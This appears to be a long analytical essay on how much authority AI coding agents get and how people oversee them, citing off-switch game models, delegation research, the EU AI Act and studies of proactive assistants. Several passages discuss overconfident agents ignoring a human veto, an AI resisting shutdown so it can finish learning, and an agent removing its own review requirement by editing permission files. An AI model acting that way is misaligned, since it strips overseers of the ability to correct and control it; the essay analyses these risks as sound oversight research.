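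Neth also distinguishes hearing an answer from having to obey it. Free information can't make the assistant's expected result worse, but a binding veto can, because the assistant has to obey even when it thinks the answer is probably wrong. In the original example, an agent that could ignore a rejection would do so whenever e was above 0.46, so the developer would still see a prompt but answering "no" would have no effect.

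This is a problem only if the assistant's confidence is unjustified. If the assistant believes an action has a 0.95 probability of being right when the true probability is 0.7, it will calculate that bypassing the overseer who errs 10% of the time gains 0.05 per decision, when it actually loses 4.7. Some of the agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were overconfident by much more than 25 percentage points.

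Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculated exactly when confidence outweighs deference in one version of the game. The assistant's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human's decisions are. The assistant defers only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

If the assistant's uncertainty halves and its estimate stays the same, the most erratic human it will defer to is a quarter as erratic as before.

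An AI therefore tends to defer less as it learns what people want. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that can learn people's preferences by watching them will eventually have nothing left to learn from their vetoes. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can finish learning and then act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had also listed the AI's other sources of information as a limitation of their result.

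An AI that had learned people's preferences correctly would need little correction. A concern raised on Arbital is that nobody knows how to specify the AI's initial uncertainty so that it learns the right preferences. The argument is about very capable systems, but a mild version could apply to a coding agent that remembers a developer's past choices. Each accepted change could make the agent more confident in a slightly wrong estimate of what the developer wants.

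One response is to stop relying on the assistant's doubt. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference a separate objective and weights it so heavily that no task reward can outweigh it. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's summary of a reply to the off-switch game, argues for guarantees that depend on something like one small, verified module rather than on the AI's whole model of human preferences. A permission system that runs outside the agent is closer to the second approach. Either approach would also enforce the overseer's mistakes, so the overseer's accuracy matters even more.

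The veto regains much of its value when the stakes are high. If the harmful outcome means a loss of 200 instead of 20, an agent that is 95% confident would lose 0.5 on average by acting alone. Asking would gain 9.5 − 19.5e on average, which is better than doing nothing as long as e is below 0.49.

### A veto that loses value over time

So far we have held e fixed, but an overseer's accuracy may depend on practice. If delegation raised e from 0.1 to 0.3, the yield of each later check would fall from 5.7 to 3.1, a loss of 2,600 over 1,000 checks. Horvitz's rule applies to one decision at a time, so it leaves out this loss.

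Suppose that doing 200 tasks by hand would keep e at 0.1, and that doing each one by hand costs 5 more than delegating it. Because of that extra cost, the rule would reject doing any of them by hand. Yet 385 later checks would recover the total extra cost of 1,000.

The loss can also change who decides. With a penalty of 3 per question, asking the practised overseer yields 2.7, which is better than acting alone. After the overseer's skills decline, asking yields 0.1, so the agent should stop asking at that point, but this removes the overseer's remaining practice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a similar outcome, in which people can still delegate but can't accurately judge the results.

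*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this kind of feedback. In the model, a person's skill grows on tasks they do alone and decays on tasks they delegate, and they delegate more whenever the AI's work scores better than their own. If the share of delegated tasks is fixed, skill settles at one level, but if that share responds to performance, the two stable outcomes are high skill with no delegation and minimum skill with complete delegation.

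Small differences at the start can determine which outcome a person reaches. With the model's default settings, the AI's skill is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person with the same skill reaches the low-skill outcome if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.8 instead, the limit for that person falls to one-ninth or less. With a better AI, more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome because delegating stays beneficial for longer.

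The model is theoretical, and its conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a person who never uses AI eventually reaches perfect skill and so overtakes any imperfect AI. If people's skill levels off below the AI's, delegation needn't lower performance in the long run. The model also measures how well people do tasks alone, and their ability to check an agent's work may decline at a different rate. Experiments are needed to find out whether developers' skills do fall.

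Better agents could also make the decline matter less. At 95% confidence and with the original harm of 20, even the practised overseer adds nothing, so losing skill makes no difference. But if the harm is 200, the same rise in e lowers the yield of each check from 7.55 to 3.65. Skill loss is most serious where agents are usually right but their rare mistakes do great harm.

### Measurements that would test the example

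To replace the invented numbers, someone would have to audit a random sample of proposals, including rejected ones, and find how many were harmful and how much it would cost to repair the damage. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) offers a way to measure the value of an answer. It gives agents planning problems in which a person holds some of the facts, then calculates, for each fact, how much worse the plan could be if that fact stayed hidden.

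To measure overseer error, a company could mix proposals with known answers into ordinary reviews. It would need both good and harmful ones because, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out, a test that counts only the errors people catch would give a perfect score to someone who rejected everything. The paper recommends d′, a measure from signal detection theory that combines the rates of wrong approvals and wrong rejections to show how well a person tells good from bad. The overseer's d′ is about 2.6 when e is 0.1 and 1.0 when e is 0.3, while someone who approves everything scores 0.

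To test the decline, researchers could randomly assign developers to delegate more or less for several months, then compare both error rates. If reviews were independent, about 60 planted proposals of each kind per group would usually be enough to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 30%. Huang and Vishnoi also recommend having developers do randomly chosen tasks without AI, because the tasks people choose to do themselves aren't a fair sample of their skill. If heavy delegators still erred only 10% of the time, the predicted fall from 5.7 to 3.1 would be wrong.

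## Which decisions should stay with the human, and who draws the line?

When a developer chooses which commands an agent may run without asking, that choice covers thousands of actions and is often made in a few seconds, whereas answering a permission prompt covers only one action. Choosing what the agent may do without asking is a meta-decision. People made meta-decisions about colleagues, officials and spouses long before they made them about software.

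### Deciding how to decide

Decisions take time and effort, and people know they sometimes get them wrong. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998) describe eight strategies that people adopt in advance, either to avoid deciding case by case or to make each case easier. The paper calls choosing among these strategies a second-order decision, and choosing in a particular case a first-order decision. The coding examples here are invented.

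| Strategy | Example with a coding agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The agent never runs commands on the live customer database | It blocks harmless commands too |
| Presumption | The agent installs security updates unless something unusual turns up | Someone has to notice the unusual case |
| Standard | The agent asks before any "risky" change | Someone has to interpret "risky" every time |
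| Routine | The developer runs every test before each merge | Some runs are a waste of time |
| Small steps | The agent changes one page of the shop, and the team waits a week before continuing | Many sensible steps can add up to a bad result |
| Picking | The agent takes either of two similar packages at random | The difference may matter later |
| Heuristic | The developer accepts any change that passes the tests | The tests may miss the fault |
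| Delegation | The developer turns on auto-approve | The agent may be unreliable |

A presumption differs from a rule with exceptions when information is missing. Suppose the rule is to install every update except those that change a package's licence. An agent that can't tell whether the licence changed has no instruction to follow. Under a presumption in favour of installing, it installs the update unless it has evidence that the licence changed. An agent working overnight will often lack such information, so the instruction's wording affects what it does.

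Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's basic criterion is to minimise the combined burden of making decisions and harm from mistakes. Rules take a lot of thought beforehand and little afterwards, so they suit decisions that recur often. Delegation takes little thought beforehand and passes the later work to someone else. It makes sense when a trustworthy delegate is available and the person delegating would struggle to decide well or write a workable rule.

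Small steps are better when nobody can foresee the consequences, provided each step is reversible. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit cite computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. Participants tried to solve the problems of a simulated region with measures such as improving cattle care and drilling wells. Most eventually caused calamities. The few who succeeded looked for side effects and took small, reversible steps.

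Second-order strategies can also address harm that isn't apparent in any single decision. One cigarette may be worth smoking on its own even though the habit is disastrous, so a smoker may adopt a rule rather than decide about each cigarette. A developer who wants to stay in practice could make a rule of doing every tenth repair by hand.

### Trusting advice is only one strategy

Benk and Sokol (2026) apply this scheme to advice from AI in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. Most research on such advice concerns trust calibration, or getting people to trust a system as much as it deserves. Benk and Sokol point out that acting on a recommendation is a form of delegation. A researcher who asks only whether the user's trust was justified therefore ignores the other seven strategies.

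Their example is a hiker who reaches a fork in thick fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right to be trusted about the distance, but the hiker might have done better to wait, turn back or call someone more experienced.

Benk and Sokol distinguish three levels at which AI can help: making a choice, selecting a strategy for choosing, and structuring the decision by working out its goals and alternatives. Suppose a developer asks an agent which of two packages would speed up a slow page in an online shop. Choosing the package is the lowest level. At the middle level, the developer decides whether to measure both packages, try one on a single page or let the agent choose. At the top level, the developer asks whether the page needs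 to be faster, or whether the shop should drop the feature that slows it down.

Benk and Sokol offer an argument but no experiment, and they accept that trust calibration works when the options and possible outcomes are known. This is true of much programming. For example, a developer who wants to stop a checkout page from charging tax twice mainly needs to know whether the agent's fix works. Benk and Sokol's criticism is stronger when a developer asks for a design, because the agent's answer may determine the goals as well as the method.

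### Keeping the decision to delegate

If people can't make every decision themselves, perhaps they need only keep the power to decide which ones to delegate. Floridi and Cowls (2019) call this "meta-autonomy" in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, which reduces 47 principles from six prominent sets of ethical principles for AI to five, including human autonomy. They argue that people should choose which decisions to make themselves. People may hand over a decision for a strong enough reason, such as a machine doing it better, but should always be able to take it back. For example, a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly the plane.

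In an interview for *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene similarly said that people don't mind machines making decisions, but want to have decided which ones the machines make. He gave the example of a walking robot, whose operator doesn't want to choose where each foot lands and is happy to leave that to the robot as long as it obeys higher-level commands.

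This view is attractive. A compiler chooses the machine instructions that carry out a developer's code, and nobody thinks developers have lost control of their software because of it. Someone who insisted on making every decision about the work itself couldn't use a compiler or delegate to colleagues. A developer who delegates test repairs but keeps every decision about customer data exercises control by dividing the work, and gains time for the decisions that matter more.

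But Greene also noticed that the principle is hard to violate, because people build AI systems and so have, in some sense, delegated every decision those systems make. The principle needs conditions to rule anything out. The person must have actually chosen to delegate this kind of decision, know roughly how the machine will make it, and be able to take it back. Four objections suggest that users of coding agents often fail to meet these conditions.

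### Earlier steps fix the options

A person can make the final choice and still have little influence on the result. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur describes this problem from experience of building AI in government. When a government consults the public on a policy, it may receive many responses, and an AI system can label the main themes of each. Choosing those themes takes judgement and discards information. The labels then shape the story policymakers hear and which policies seem reasonable, so part of the decision is settled before officials make the final choice.

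Similarly, a developer might ask an agent for ways to store customers' addresses and receive three designs that all depend on the same company's database. The agent has then in effect chosen the supplier, even though the developer is free to choose among the designs.

One reply is that human assistants narrow options too. benjosaur concedes that different civil servants would also label the responses differently, so a different outcome doesn't prove that people have lost control. Some steps involve no judgement, such as forwarding a certain report to a certain address, and automating those takes no control away from the person who decides later.

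Developers can also reduce the problem by writing down the requirements before seeing any designs, then asking the agent which alternatives it rejected and why. This won't reveal options the agent never considered. So the objection doesn't rule out delegation, but a developer who wants to make a decision themselves has to do some of the work that leads up to it.

### Defaults decide for people who never choose

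Many people never open an agent's settings, so if auto-approve is on by default, they delegate decisions without choosing to. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe paternalism as delegation without consent, and a default that nobody notices comes close to that. Even a developer who reads the settings may have no say in them, because an employer has fixed them for everyone. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the power to make or delegate decisions is unequally distributed, and that a small fraction of humanity develops the technology.

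But delegation would save little effort if people had to choose everything themselves. Second-order decisions also take effort, and Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think it is often fortunate that people don't make them deliberately. A developer who had to configure two hundred permissions before starting work would probably click through them all.

Contract law has a more useful answer. When a contract doesn't cover something, courts apply a default term. Sometimes they choose the term that most parties would have wanted. At other times they choose one that pushes the better-informed party to speak up, because that party will lose the case if it leaves the matter unclear.

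Both methods could work for coding agents. A vendor could let the agent read project files by default, since most developers would agree to that. It could leave deletion and spending off by default, so that the vendor has to explain the risks before a developer turns them on. The vendor knows far more than a new user about how the agent fails, and the second kind of default gives it a reason to share that knowledge. But the vendor also has a commercial reason to make the explanation reassuring, so the method works better if someone else can check it.

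### The agent decides when to ask

An agent that follows Horvitz's rule asks the developer a question only when it judges the question worth the interruption. The developer still answers the questions the agent asks, but by choosing which ones to ask, the agent already partly decides which decisions stay with the developer.

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe the same complication among people, where a delegate can adopt rules, proceed by small steps, flip a coin or delegate the matter to somebody else. Congress, for example, delegates taxation to the Internal Revenue Service, which then writes its own rules. Greene asks of a flexible machine, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee mustn't murder anybody or spend all the company's money on it, because employees understand such limits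 without being told.

Institutions can partly address this problem by letting a delegate advise but not act, overturning its decisions or ending the delegation. With a coding agent, a company can also enforce some limits outside the agent. For example, it can deny the agent's account permission to change the live database, which blocks even changes the agent would have made without asking.

Rules of this kind are still crude. One that blocks the delete command stops an agent from deleting temporary files but lets it overwrite an important file with a blank one. Nobody can list every such case, so the agent will have to interpret some instructions. A developer can at most confine its discretion to actions that are easy to reverse and set firm limits on the rest. Losing that much control seems acceptable. Greene's operator likewise leaves each footstep to the robot, which is reasonable if a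 bad step causes only a stumble.

### Limits set without understanding

The most serious objection follows from Floridi and Cowls's own framework, which says that people need to know how an AI would act in their place before they choose who should decide. A developer who no longer understands the code can't judge which parts are dangerous to delegate. They might forbid changes to the payment page but allow changes to a shared date function, without realising that the payment page uses it to calculate refunds.

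Taking a decision back would also be harder. A pilot who has forgotten how to fly can still switch off the autopilot, but that would be unwise. Floridi and Cowls require only that people can override a delegation "in principle", so this pilot would meet their requirement.

People often delegate to experts whose work they don't understand. Patients, for example, choose surgeons by their qualifications and results. Not understanding a task can even be a good reason to delegate it, since an expert will make fewer mistakes. A developer could likewise set an agent's limits according to how often its past changes caused faults.

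This reply works only if somebody else understands the work. Patients rely on surgeons whom other surgeons train, examine and sometimes discipline. If most developers delegated the same work to similar agents, fewer people would understand software well enough to check the agents in this way. A track record is also less informative about rare disasters than about common faults, and the limits are mainly meant to prevent rare disasters. Meta-autonomy therefore depends on some people keeping first-order skill, though not every developer needs to keep all of it.

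### Four things to delegate

"Delegating a task" can mean several things. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, separate four kinds of authority, and a team could grant each of them to an agent or withhold it:

- **Execution** is carrying out a defined task, such as repairing the double sales tax.
- **Decomposition** is breaking a task down. An agent asked to replace the shop's payment service might divide the job into five stages and choose their order.
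- **Initiation** is starting a task without an outside trigger, as when an agent finds a slow page and opens a pull request to speed it up.
- **Reconfiguration** is changing the working arrangement itself. The agent might bring in a second agent, drop a reviewer or change the tests that new code has to pass.

Execution is the easiest decision to delegate, because a developer can inspect the result and often reverse it. If the assistant also decides how to break a task into steps, it affects which options remain by the time the developer looks. If it decides which tasks to start, it affects how colleagues spend their time, since somebody has to review the pull request even if nobody wanted it.

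The case for keeping a decision with people is strongest for reconfiguration, because every other limit depends on it. An agent that can remove the requirement for human review can give itself any other authority. This can happen by accident if the permission settings are in a file that the agent may edit. A team can reasonably let an agent propose a new configuration, but a person should have to approve it through a system that the agent can't change.

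Hasan and colleagues also arrange these kinds of authority into five levels, from a passive tool to an "autonomous orchestrator" with all four. The levels are less useful than the list because they add execution first, then decomposition and initiation together, so no level fits an assistant that looks for bugs unprompted but may not fix them. Despite its name, the "proactive actor" may start only subtasks within work that someone has assigned. They illustrated the scheme with a tool for analysing software requirements, but didn't test whether it helps teams.

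More usefully, they suggest that authority should depend on the task and its context as well as on the agent. The same agent might start repairs on its own in an experimental project but only suggest them in medical software. Feng and colleagues' five user roles range from operator to observer, and one person could likewise switch between them within a single day as the task and context change.

### What people say they would delegate

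Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 adults in the United States who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life. Each participant saw one randomly chosen scenario from each area, which produced 2,601 ratings. For the main question, participants rated how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

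| Area | Average amount people wanted AI to do (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Workplace | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Few answers were at the extremes. People wanted AI to do none of the task in 16% of ratings and all of it in 15%. Outside mental health, the averages were within half a point of one another.

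Trust in the AI agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. After adjusting for the other factors they measured, Wheeler and colleagues found that each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with 0.47 more points of desired automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted slightly less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns varied a lot between areas but made no measurable difference after adjustment.

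How much collaboration people thought a task needed didn't predict how much of it they wanted to hand over. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that execution, collaboration, leadership and authority are separate. Someone may want an agent to do nearly all of a job and still want to be involved throughout. For example, one respondent wanted an agent to find suitable times for an appointment but ask for approval before confirming one.

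Wheeler and colleagues describe a general preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and people keep authority over important decisions. Their data support the preference for delegating work better than the preference for keeping authority. Of 2,156 written answers about how the AI should work, 66% asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked it to carry out the task, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly reserved the right to approve, choose or override. Perhaps the others took their authority for granted, as Greene's manager does. They may also not have thought about it, in which case the AI's default settings will determine which decisions they keep.

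The survey is also limited as a guide for coding agents because the respondents weren't a sample of developers, they judged imaginary tasks, and 62% already had a positive attitude to AI. Wheeler and colleagues cite an earlier study by Shao and colleagues, which covered 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. Workers in that study most often wanted an equal partnership with AI, and for nearly half the tasks they wanted more human involvement than experts considered technically necessary.

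Neither result settles which decisions should stay with the human. Workers may want too much involvement because they underestimate the technology, or experts may overlook nontechnical reasons for involvement. And if trust largely determines what people delegate, people who trust an agent too much will give it too much authority.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that no one should build agents that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

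Mitchell and colleagues rank systems on five levels. At the lowest, a model's output has no effect on what a program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They considered how moving up these levels affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, drawing on research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news reports.

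Mitchell and colleagues' argument against full autonomy is most convincing on security. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can block dangerous actions in advance, for example by preventing the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes new code may be able to take dangerous actions that nobody foresaw. Errors also compound over many steps, and people who have come to trust a system are less likely to catch them. Mitchell and colleagues find many foreseeable harms and "no clear benefit" from full autonomy, so they favour semi-autonomous systems that people keep some control over.

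They support this with the example of a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people averted disaster by comparing the alert with other warning systems.

A critic could object to the paper's definition of full autonomy. The table of levels counts any model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include the agent that repaired the sales tax, even if a developer approved every command. The introduction adds the words "beyond predefined constraints", which might exclude an agent confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to live data. The security argument is strong against agents with unlimited freedom to run code, but much weaker against an agent that writes code freely inside limits it can't alter.

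The claim about benefits is also doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that more autonomous agents could be more helpful, more efficient and more relevant to each user. Their conclusion depends on semi-autonomous agents providing nearly all of those benefits, but they offer no measurements to show this.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give two reasons why people might want an AI to have considerable autonomy. First, a user often can't specify every step in advance, just as a taxi passenger can't list every turn of the wheel. Second, some decisions can't wait for a person's answer, such as when a driverless car has to avoid a collision. They accept that this autonomy reduces human control and creates new risks. The first reason applies well to programming, but the second seldom does, because a coding agent can nearly always wait, except perhaps when a website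 is failing or under attack at night.

Human control also isn't automatically safer, because an overseer who makes enough mistakes can do worse than an agent acting alone. In the false alarm, the human check was valuable because people had other instruments to consult. A developer who reads only the agent's own account of its work has no such second source. Mitchell and Ghosh have since argued, with Passi, that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

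After these replies, the paper still makes a good case for limits the agent can't remove and for having humans decide when harm would be irreversible, but it doesn't show that a person must approve each piece of code before it runs.

### What European law requires

Legislators can also draw the line. The European Union's AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, and Article 14, as adopted in 2024, requires companies to design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The article includes a specific warning about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

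Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a human on the loop may be enough. It doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The article is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two competent people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On paper, at least, this partly answers the objection about overseers who don't understand the work.

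These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. Most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, shows the whole Act taking full effect in 2028.

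Even then, Article 14 probably won't apply to an ordinary coding assistant. Stand-alone systems are listed as high-risk according to their purpose. The National Law Review names employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the listed areas, and writing software isn't one of them. A coding tool could count as high-risk if an employer used it to evaluate developers' performance, or to assign them work according to their behaviour or personal traits. If a coding agent helps build a system that decides who gets a loan, the requirement to allow for human oversight applies only to the loan system. The vendors, employers and developers who choose the settings therefore decide the limits for most coding agents.

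## How well do today's assistants judge when to step in and where to stop?

Any agent has to apply the limits set for it while it works, and a proactive agent also has to judge when to step in. Researchers have tested both abilities, but the timing studies are small and most tests of limits use simulated users, so neither gives a dependable error rate for everyday work. They are better evidence of which mistakes are common and why.

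### Three moments to offer help

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional developers who each used ProAIDE in their own work for five working days in May and June 2025. ProAIDE is an assistant that offers unrequested advice on code quality. It runs inside Fleet, a code editor from JetBrains, which employs Kuo and Sergeyuk.

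ProAIDE could speak up at three points:

- **Ambiguous prompt.** The developer asks the editor's AI to change some code but leaves out something it needs, such as which error to fix.
- **Declined edit.** The developer turns down a change that the AI proposed.
- **After a commit.** The developer has just saved a finished set of changes to the project's history.

A small notice appeared each time, and the developer could open the advice, dismiss the notice or ignore it. Developers opened 52% of the 155 notices that followed a commit and 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous prompt. They opened only 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit, and dismissed 62%. One participant said these felt "like advertisement".

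The gap between 52% and 46% could easily be due to chance. The gap between commits and declined edits is more convincing, although it is based on 39 notices, and some developers probably received several of them. Timing may also not be the only cause, because after a commit ProAIDE offered to review finished work, whereas after a declined edit it returned to something the developer had just refused.

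Opening a suggestion also doesn't mean it helped. Only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable, and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The number of machines in use fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day, so the later results come mostly from people who chose to continue.

Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took an average of 45 seconds to accept or copy a proactive suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for one they had requested. They take this as a sign that well-timed help fits what the developer is already thinking about. But most of the proactive suggestions were patches developers could apply directly, while 42% of the requested ones were example snippets that needed adapting. Developers might also have checked the proactive suggestions less.

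The designers, not the assistant, chose all three moments for it to step in. A language model judged whether a prompt was ambiguous, but the most successful trigger was a fixed rule to step in after every commit. Bui and Evangelopoulos's scale of initiative would class that rule as scheduled behaviour, the middle level. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people can choose good moments for an assistant than that an assistant can choose them itself.

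### How often and how soon

An assistant can raise a programmer's output and still be unwelcome. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had 65 students program for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive versions. The standard version showed three suggestions after the student had been idle for five seconds, with at least 20 seconds between sets, and responded immediately when a program produced an error. A second version could also preview a suggestion inside the student's code. The third, called persistent, cut the minimum gap between sets to five seconds, showed five suggestions at a time and left out some guiding prompts.

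| Version | Increase in tests passed, compared with ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18% | 90% |
| With preview | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | 12% | 47% |

Students with the persistent version still got more done than they did with ordinary chat, but many found it distracting. They opened more suggestions per task than students with the standard version (9.5 against 6.4) and copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), though these two differences could be due to chance. A company that measured only output would have missed the distraction. In Mark, Gudith and Klocke's study, office workers similarly finished faster when interrupted but were under more stress.

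The productivity gains are harder to attribute to initiative, because the proactive versions could also see the student's code. Students using the ordinary chat assistant had to paste in whatever they wanted it to consider, and one participant preferred the proactive assistant for this reason. Comparing the proactive versions with each other avoids this problem, but the persistent version differed from the standard one in three ways, so the study can't show how much of the annoyance came from frequency alone.

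The case for an assistant that learns its timing often relies on Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*. Their assistant proposed code as developers typed, and acceptance rose from 4.9% to 18.6% over about two months. The study had three phases:

1. The assistant made a suggestion after every keystroke, and developers accepted 4.9%.
2. It waited for a fixed pause of between 0.6 and 1.4 seconds, depending on the day, and developers accepted 15.4%.
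3. It adjusted the pause every minute, shortening it when developers had recently accepted more suggestions. It also waited slightly longer when a language model judged that the developer was debugging. Developers accepted 18.6%.

About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from waiting a moment before making a suggestion, without any learning. Bui and Evangelopoulos attribute the whole improvement to delays that respond to feedback, which overstates the effect of adapting them. The extra 3.2 points from adaptation are only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the test treats each suggestion as independent even though nine people produced all the data. Because the phases ran one after another, the developers had also had more practice by the third phase.

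The acceptance rate can also rise without developers accepting more suggestions. They accepted 267 of 5,460 suggestions in the first phase and 192 of 1,032 in the last. The phases differed in length, so the counts aren't directly comparable, but most of the change in the rate came from the assistant showing far fewer suggestions. Showing fewer spares developers from dismissing text they never wanted, but it isn't evidence that the assistant had become better at finding moments when they needed help.

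### Working out what to offer

Good timing helps little if the assistant misreads what the person wants. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants on a simulated phone, from working out what the user wants to acting on it. In the paper's example, the user has a half-finished shopping list and receives a text from a roommate who has run out of soap. The assistant should notice the connection, offer to add soap to the list and add it if the user agrees. A second language model plays the user and has to move from screen to screen, while the assistant can reach every app directly.

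The benchmark, PARE, has 143 such tasks. In April 2026 the best models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, each succeeded in about 42% of runs. Given four attempts at each task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet succeeded at least once on 61% of tasks but every time on only 18%. Newer models have since replaced all the leading models tested, so 42% is a poor guide to what assistants can do now.

GPT-5 made a proposal in 28% of its turns and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 13%, yet GPT-5 succeeded less often. Some proposals came too early, and the simulated user looked for more information before answering, for example by opening an email after seeing only part of its notification. This happened with 18% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals and 75% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model.

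*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, September 2026) presents a newer test, which follows simulated users through ten scenarios that each last seven to ten days. Timing in this test covers both when to speak and when to use shared computing power. Across 23 combinations of model and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), agents had particular trouble postponing work that competed with what the user was doing. Skill at tasks was only weakly correlated with timing (r = 0.31), so a more capable agent won't necessarily be better at choosing when to act.

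### Why acceptance rates mislead

In the PARE test, simulated users accepted 64% of the proposals from Qwen 3 4B, another small model, but it succeeded in only 18.5% of runs. It often proposed something reasonable and then failed to carry it out. Users accepted fewer proposals from Gemini 3 Flash than from Claude 4.5 Sonnet (67% against 78%), but the two models succeeded equally often. Fu and colleagues also found that people accept help that comes at the wrong moment, so an accepted proposal can still be a needless interruption.

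An acceptance rate also leaves out every moment when the assistant said nothing. Bui and Evangelopoulos therefore propose three measures that cover silence, evidence and learning, but have not yet used them to score any agent.

*Insight Decision Quality* (IDQ) is the average score for the agent's choices at a series of decision points:

IDQ = (1/T) × Σ S(a, a\*, s)

T is the number of decision points. At each one, the score S, from 0 to 1, compares the agent's choice, a, with a reference choice, a\*, given the developer's situation, s. The possible choices, described earlier, are notify, question, draft and stay silent. People label the reference choices in advance, using only what the agent could have known at the time.

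Suppose a developer's day contains 20 decision points, and the agent should speak at four of them. Each right choice scores 1 and each wrong one scores 0.

| Agent | Messages shown | Messages accepted | Acceptance rate | IDQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks once, correctly | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.85 |
| Speaks at all four right moments and two wrong ones | 6 | 4 | 67% | 0.90 |
| Never speaks | 0 | 0 | none | 0.80 |

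IDQ reverses the ranking by acceptance. But the agent that never speaks still scores 0.80, because silence is usually right, so an IDQ score means little unless the evaluator also reports the score for permanent silence. The ranking also depends on partial credit. If a missed opportunity scores 0.5 instead of 0, the agent that speaks once rises to 0.925 and the silent one ties with the talkative one at 0.90. Someone has to decide how bad a missed warning is compared with a needless one, as with the utilities in Horvitz's rule.

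The *Context Grounding Score* (CGS) measures whether the agent's messages rest on the right evidence. For each message, it combines the fraction of cited evidence that is relevant and the fraction of relevant evidence that the agent cited into an F1 score. For example, if five facts support a warning and the agent cites three of them plus one irrelevant fact, the fractions are 3/4 and 3/5, and the score is 0.67. A message that contains an unsupported claim scores zero.

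*Learning Lift* (LL) compares two otherwise identical agents at the same later decision points. It is the IDQ of the agent that has learned from the developer's feedback minus the IDQ of the one that hasn't. A negative lift could mean that the learning agent overreacted, for example by hiding every security warning after the developer dismissed one.

Companies selling coding agents don't appear to make such measurements possible yet. Bui and Evangelopoulos audited Cursor Background Agents, Cursor Automations, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, Claude Code Routines and their own employer's Jules, and found that none was situation-aware. No product's documentation described the agent calculating how disruptive an interruption would be or choosing to stay silent. Only Cursor Automations showed partial evidence of learning from an individual developer's responses. It has a memory, but its documentation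 didn't make clear whether that memory affects what it shows.

All five coding agents could reach developers who hadn't opened a separate tool, so they could interrupt, but their documentation described no way of judging whether an interruption was worthwhile. The audit reflects documentation from around May 2026, and products may do things their makers don't document. Bui and Evangelopoulos also found partial versions of these features in related products, so coding agents probably lack them more because of their makers' priorities than because of technical difficulty.

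### Acting beyond the request

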